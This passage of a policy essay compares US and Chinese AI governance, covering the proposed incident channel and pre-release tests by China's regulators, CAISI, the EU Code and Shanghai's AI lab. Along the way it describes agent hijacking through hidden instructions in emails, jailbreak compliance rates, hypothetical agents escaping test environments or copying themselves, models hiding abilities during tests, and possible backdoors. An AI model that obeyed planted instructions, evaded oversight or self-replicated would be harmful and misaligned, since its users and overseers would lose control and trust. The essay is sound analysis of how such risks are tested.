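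Xinhua reports a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent reports an agreement. The two accounts also differ in scope, because Bessent's covers only cases involving armed forces. If an AI agent escaped from a bank's test environment and began moving customers' money, it would be outside human control in Xi's sense, but Bessent's version would not apply.

Bessent's wording is also imprecise about military use. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is "involved" in the decision, even though the system has made most of it. The first part covers "any" military decision, but the second rules out autonomy only for "major" actions. His wording still goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

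The gap between the governments may be smaller than these two accounts suggest. In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations about a week earlier, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and he did not limit this to military use. The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. There is little from the White House to compare it with, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, published after the Shenzhen meeting, reports that the White House had not yet released a readout.

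Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University asked both governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they could not use the same phrase to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Neither Xi's sentence nor Bessent's specifies whether control belongs to a system's operator, the state or humanity as a whole.

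The English reports also add some confusion. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the same remark by Xi using "safety" in its headline and "AI security risks" in its text.

### The incident channel

Bessent described the channel in his November speech as a direct line on which either country could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. For example, if an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, the country affected may have only minutes to judge whether its rival ordered an attack or lost control of the system. A quick message from the rival could help if the affected country believed it.

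The governments have not published a threshold for using the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, notes that the announcement gives no starting date and does not specify which incidents would justify a call or what information each side would share. Before the summit, the US had proposed a channel for certain AI-related "national security incidents", according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but the published sentence does not include that limit.

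Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one to be an autonomous agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

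If an American company's agent escaped from a test, entered a Chinese firm's server, read some files and stopped, Triolo's trigger would require a warning, but Chan's probably would not. The case would fit Sisson's first category, but her categories don't determine which incidents are serious enough to report. If a human spy stole model weights, the theft would fit neither of her categories until somebody used the model in an attack.

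The US government might not know about the escaped agent, because US law would probably not require the developer to report it. Triolo therefore thinks both governments need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents before they can agree on a threshold for notifying each other of one. They would also need technical staff to apply that threshold.

### Liu Chong's case against fixed red lines

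A few days after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed a way to close such gaps. He directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. Newspim's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026), a Korean report that credits the South China Morning Post, sets out his argument.

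Liu starts from the speed of the technology. It changes so fast, he argues, that nobody can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous systems, so an abstract red line would be of little use. He would have the two countries adjust the strength of their response as a risk changes. To do that, they need terms that officials, companies and researchers in both countries understand in the same way, and he gives three examples of what they should settle:

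- at what point a system's independent behaviour becomes dangerous autonomy;
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when a growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training.

He wants the two countries to keep a minimum of joint risk management in place even if competition gets worse, and to build trust from there. He does not ask them to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters.

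The questions are notable given where Liu works, because the minister, Chen Yixin, left loss of control out of his list of six AI risks. Liu's examples are about what models do by themselves, which is much closer to version 3.0 of TC260's Framework and to the concerns of American researchers.

The EU's compute threshold, which has quickly become dated, supports part of Liu's argument. But graded responses, unlike red lines, require somebody to judge how high the risk is, and at a tense moment the US and Chinese governments would each make that judgement alone. If a model copied itself to an outside server, one government might call for an exchange of information and the other for a halt to training, and both could claim to be following the scheme.

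Some proposed limits also don't depend on how capable AI becomes. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Checking that a rival obeys these rules would be very hard. Red lines like these suit weapons, but Liu's approach is better for the development of new models.

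Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks, because so many of their best models are closed. He objects to a few leading firms in effect setting the direction of AI governance. An American negotiator would probably see the call for disclosure as a request for useful knowledge about models that China is trying to match, even if the companies withheld the models' parameters.

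### Reasons to expect little

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid concessions. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if sensitive information is protected, since a useful warning about an escaped model may reveal what the model can do.

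The dispute over chips is another obstacle. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a new American rule took effect that was meant to stop Chinese firms from using advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. The advice is sensible but may be hard to follow, because TC260 lists export controls among AI's inherent risks. A Chinese delegate could therefore raise chips in a discussion of "risks", and an American delegate could reply that they are a trade matter.

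Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to. Bessent had complained publicly about delays by Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting chip exports. Bessent leads the dialogue, but the centre that tests American models is part of Lutnick's department, so the quarrel could also affect the technical work.

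Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate rules for safety. The two statements are compatible if he means rules that each country adopts separately, which would also fit the voluntary White House Accord.

### The November round

Under the September lists, another round of the dialogue was due in November. In his speech that month, Bessent still described the exchange of practices for testing models before release as something he expected to happen. By the time the leaders met in Shenzhen, neither government had publicly reported a second session between Bessent's team and He Lifeng's.

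The Korea Times had taken the promised "exchange" to mean the meeting of the two presidents. If that is right, the exchange took place on 19 November and its main result was the language on human control. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting records Trump's call for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism. If the promised exchange was instead another session led by Bessent and He, as the Commerce Ministry's account suggests, they had until the end of the month to hold it.

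## Whether different words go with different tests

When Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share practices for testing models before release, he assumed that they test for comparable things. Governments may run the same tests or different ones, whether or not they use the word "safety" in the same way. Test instructions are better evidence of what governments test for than speeches are, because they give sample sizes and pass marks.

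### China's test before launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first writes its own exam. The rules come from TC260-003, the technical document of February 2024, and from the national standard that followed it, GB/T 45654. According to the full text of the latter, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the provider needs three banks of questions and should update them at least once a month:

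- **Risk questions (at least 2,000).** These try to draw out each of the 31 listed risks. There must be at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks that concern "core socialist values" or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the rest, such as leaked trade secrets or inaccurate medical information.
- **Questions to refuse (at least 500).** They cover the same 17 risks.
- **Questions to answer (at least 500).** Their subjects include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.

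The provider then draws random samples from these banks and from its training data.

| What the provider samples | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risk questions | 1,000 questions for people to check and 1,000 for software | 90% acceptable |
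| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark would be lenient by itself. Eight of the 31 risks fall under "core socialist values", so a bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 400 on them, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200. A model could fail half of those and still pass if it answered everything else acceptably. A model just below the mark could also pass by chance. If it gave acceptable answers to 89% of a very large bank, it would reach 90% in about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions.

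The refusal tests are harder to pass. The model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It may also refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer, so a provider can't pass by training it to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The model therefore has to discuss the political system in acceptable terms. TC260 told providers in 2024 to guide their models towards "positive" content.

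GB/T 45654 is slightly looser in form than the 2024 document, which included the list of risks and all the pass marks in its requirements. The newer text keeps the 90% mark in its main text but puts the list of risks, the refusal rates and the training-data percentages in appendices marked "for reference". This changes little for a company if officials still expect those numbers.

Neither TC260-003 nor GB/T 45654 requires a test for the dangers that worry researchers most. TC260-003 warns about deception, self-replication and weapons in chapter 4, but the compulsory assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8. GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks, with no separate entry for any of these dangers. An answer containing a recipe for nerve gas would probably fail for promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, but a provider doesn't have to measure whether its model could help a novice make the gas.

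### What registration with the CAC adds

These numbers matter in practice because of registration, which Chinese officials call filing. Under TC260-003, the provider sends the authorities a report that marks every provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must all sign. A provider that builds its service on someone else's foundation model must use one that has already been filed.

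A provider that misses a pass mark can explain that it achieved the same effect by other means, or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later. The report then concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not say what officials must do with such a report, so the decision remains with them.

The CAC also tests models itself. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, July 2024) reports that CAC officials put batches of questions to companies' models, and that many of the questions are about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi. This test is riskier for a company than its own, because the company doesn't choose the questions.

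It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the rest. CSET (2025) doubts that developers rushing out new models will follow all the requirements for labelling and sampling data. It also notes that China has often published the full text of new standards months late. GB/T 45654 was issued in April 2025 but was not publicly available until the end of June.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI compares models with one another, not against a pass mark, and publishes some of the results, as its task of assessing adversaries' systems requires. In September 2025 it released an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

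Two of the tests measured security in the engineers' sense. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

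CAISI also compared prices and counted downloads, which are unrelated to safety in any of the senses used so far. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's purpose was partly commercial, though its measurements may be sound.

CAISI's later evaluations covered different things each time.

| Model and date of publication | Capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Political content |
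|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No |

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) found that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier but often cheaper than a comparable American model. The evaluation did not report whether the model would help a criminal.

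CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most informative of the later reports, and its results are less one-sided than those for DeepSeek. CAISI put the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked. When an automated system designed attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them for longer than the other Chinese and open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025 is therefore not inherent to Chinese models.

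The same report shows that refusals depend heavily on how testers word their requests. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, without saying that the purpose was malicious. The model never refused these, but a regulator who used only the first test would conclude that the safeguards worked.

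In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer could therefore count against a model as much as a usable one.

The comparison is also uneven, because CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers but tested the safeguards of the American models in their public versions, which include extra filters outside the model. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might give different results. Its method is reasonable for an American company that wants to run GLM-5.2 itself, particularly since anyone with the weights can try to remove the refusals. It is less useful for predicting what an ordinary user of Z.ai's service would see. Like CAISI's tests of the Chinese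 models, the Chinese standard looks at the model's direct output, applying the 90% mark before any further processing.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On the browser tasks, it scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

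A high score can therefore be a good or a bad result. The American models were better at hacking, so by this measure they were more dangerous. The institutes had switched off these models' outer filters to measure their full capability, but the public versions have those filters on. Kimi K3 was less capable, but its developer was about to publish the weights, after which nobody could withdraw them.

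### Political content, tested in opposite directions

CAISI and the Chinese regulators both test what models write about Chinese politics, but they reward opposite answers. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, according to the technology site iHLS. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such claims 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

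In December 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These results can't be compared with September's because the questions had changed.

If a user asks in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, an answer that follows the Party's account would do well in the Chinese test and badly in CAISI's. An accurate account of the killings would do the reverse. A refusal might do well in both. Chinese providers may well include the question among those to refuse, and a refusal repeats no talking points, so it might do well in CAISI's test even though CAISI calls that test a measure of censorship.

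The two tests differ in other respects. A poor result in China can keep a service off the market, while a poor result at CAISI leads to a critical report. In its September test, CAISI also counted only claims it considered inaccurate or misleading, while Chinese law can prohibit an accurate statement. But CAISI looked only for one foreign government's propaganda, in line with its remit.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, states that CAISI has found ideological alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's published results do not support so strong a claim, though the writer may have seen others. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a DeepSeek model released months earlier, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English. None of CAISI's three published evaluations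 from 2026 includes a political test.

The practical danger is also disputed. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both models about detention camps for Uyghurs. The DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of the camps, but the new model described internment. This suggests that companies can train models on the output of Chinese ones without inheriting the censorship, although a single experiment by a firm that sells customised models isn't conclusive.

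Some evidence links political content to security. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe weaknesses when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If other researchers confirm this, engineers at a bank, for example, would have a technical reason to care about a test that looks purely political.

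### Europe's evaluations

Signatories of the Code of Practice must test their models for its four compulsory risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation), but the Code does not prescribe the questions. They can use question sets, simulated attacks by expert testers, or trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The Code also tells them to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, including any it might hide during a test. In most cases they must also use independent evaluators.

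Because each provider sets its own risk tiers, two companies could get the same result in a virology test and make different decisions about release. The Code has no test for political opinions. The closest risk it covers is harmful manipulation, for which testers would measure how well a model changes people's beliefs, whatever those beliefs are.

The AI Office can demand access to a model to run its own evaluations, for example when a provider's information is insufficient. In 2025 the Commission looked for contractors to develop tests for the same four risks, but its secure test environments are still under construction.

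### Chinese tests for weapons, deception and self-replication

*Anquan* testing in China extends beyond the content control found in the filing rules. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 report from the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers seven dangers: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The list includes close counterparts to all of the Code's compulsory risks except radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has no entry for political content.

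The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models and sorted the results into three zones. A developer can release a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and development or release of a red model should stop. No model reached the red zone. All of them were green for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also green for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

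These results quickly became dated, because the models of mid-2025 were much worse at hacking than those that CAISI and its British counterpart tested a year later. In February 2026 the laboratory published an updated report on five of the dangers, with harder hacking scenarios and new experiments on deception and on agents that change as they build up their own memory and tools.

The laboratory that tested whether models can copy themselves also helped draft TC260-003, which sets a test on socialist values. Its researchers evidently know the Western list of dangers and take it seriously, but they have no rule that makes companies run the self-copying tests before launching a product.

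CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has also examined coding models, including how they respond to requests for malicious code. CAISI's test with 30 hacking requests covers a similar subject, but the scores aren't necessarily comparable.

### Joint exercises and research priorities

The international network of testing institutes has checked whether its members get the same result from the same test. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's model Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered answers in several languages, and then agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyber attacks. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems, according to NIST.

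This work is slow, but it addresses differences between testers' results that a shared definition would not remove. CAISI's scores for the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which CAISI attributes to differences in instructions, software and computing budget. If two laboratories' scores for ordinary programming can differ by several points, a threshold for dangerous hacking would need very exact test conditions. China is not a member of the network, so its institutes do not take part in these comparisons.

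Scientists from China, the United States and other countries first published the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities, in 2025. They agreed on three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The document is good evidence that specialists can discuss the same dangers despite political differences between their countries. But it sets no pass marks and binds no government, and it is easier for researchers to agree on what to study than for a regulator to accept the results.

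### Where the tests diverge

The divergence is greatest in the tests that companies must carry out.

| | Required of companies | Done as research or by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment of 31 content risks before a public service launches; 90% acceptable answers | Shanghai laboratory's tests of cyber offence, biology, deception and self-replication; CAICT's tests of coding models |
| United States | No federal test before release | CAISI's tests of hacking, biology, hijacking and, in 2025, political content |
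| European Union | Evaluation of systemic risks for the most capable models; the provider sets the limits | Participation in the international network's exercises |

The lists in the right-hand column are similar, and a Chinese engineer could probably understand CAISI's hacking tests quickly. The middle column contains three different policies, and only the Chinese one has a common number.

The official terms are a poor guide to what gets tested. The US removed "safety" from its institute's name but kept testing whether models can help with weapons. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both an exam on socialist values and an experiment on self-replication. The consequences of a bad result are a better guide. China tests mainly for content when a company could lose its permission to launch, but its scientists test for much the same dangers as their foreign colleagues when the result goes into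 a research report.

CAISI's political test is the main exception to this pattern, because it is voluntary research but still follows the government's view of its adversary.

US and Chinese testing could also become more alike. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluations of AI during procurement. If agencies refused to buy models with poor results, companies would in effect have to pass these evaluations to sell to them. China could add tests for hacking or self-replication to its filing rules, and the Shanghai laboratory's work suggests that it would have existing research to build on.

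### Tests that governments don't publish

Governments publish only some of their tests. The former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the government kept the results internal for months. CAISI also tests American models by agreement with their developers, and few of the details are public. In China, companies' filing reports and the CAC's test results are not normally public.

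The tests missing from public reports are probably not a random selection. A government has good reason to publish a finding that a rival's model is easy to hijack, but also to keep secret a method for getting a model to design a pathogen. Tests for the most serious shared dangers are therefore the most likely to be secret, so public reports may make the governments look more different than they are. Some of those tests may not exist at all. The lack of a published Chinese government test for help with biological weapons is weak evidence about whether there is one.

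Hidden backdoors are an example. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Semafor reported in July that nobody had produced solid evidence of backdoors that steal users' data. The committee report's classified annex might contain such evidence, or it might deal with something else. Foreign governments that can't read it have to decide whether to trust the American warning, just as American officials would have to decide whether to trust a Chinese statement that a model had passed its *anquan* assessment.
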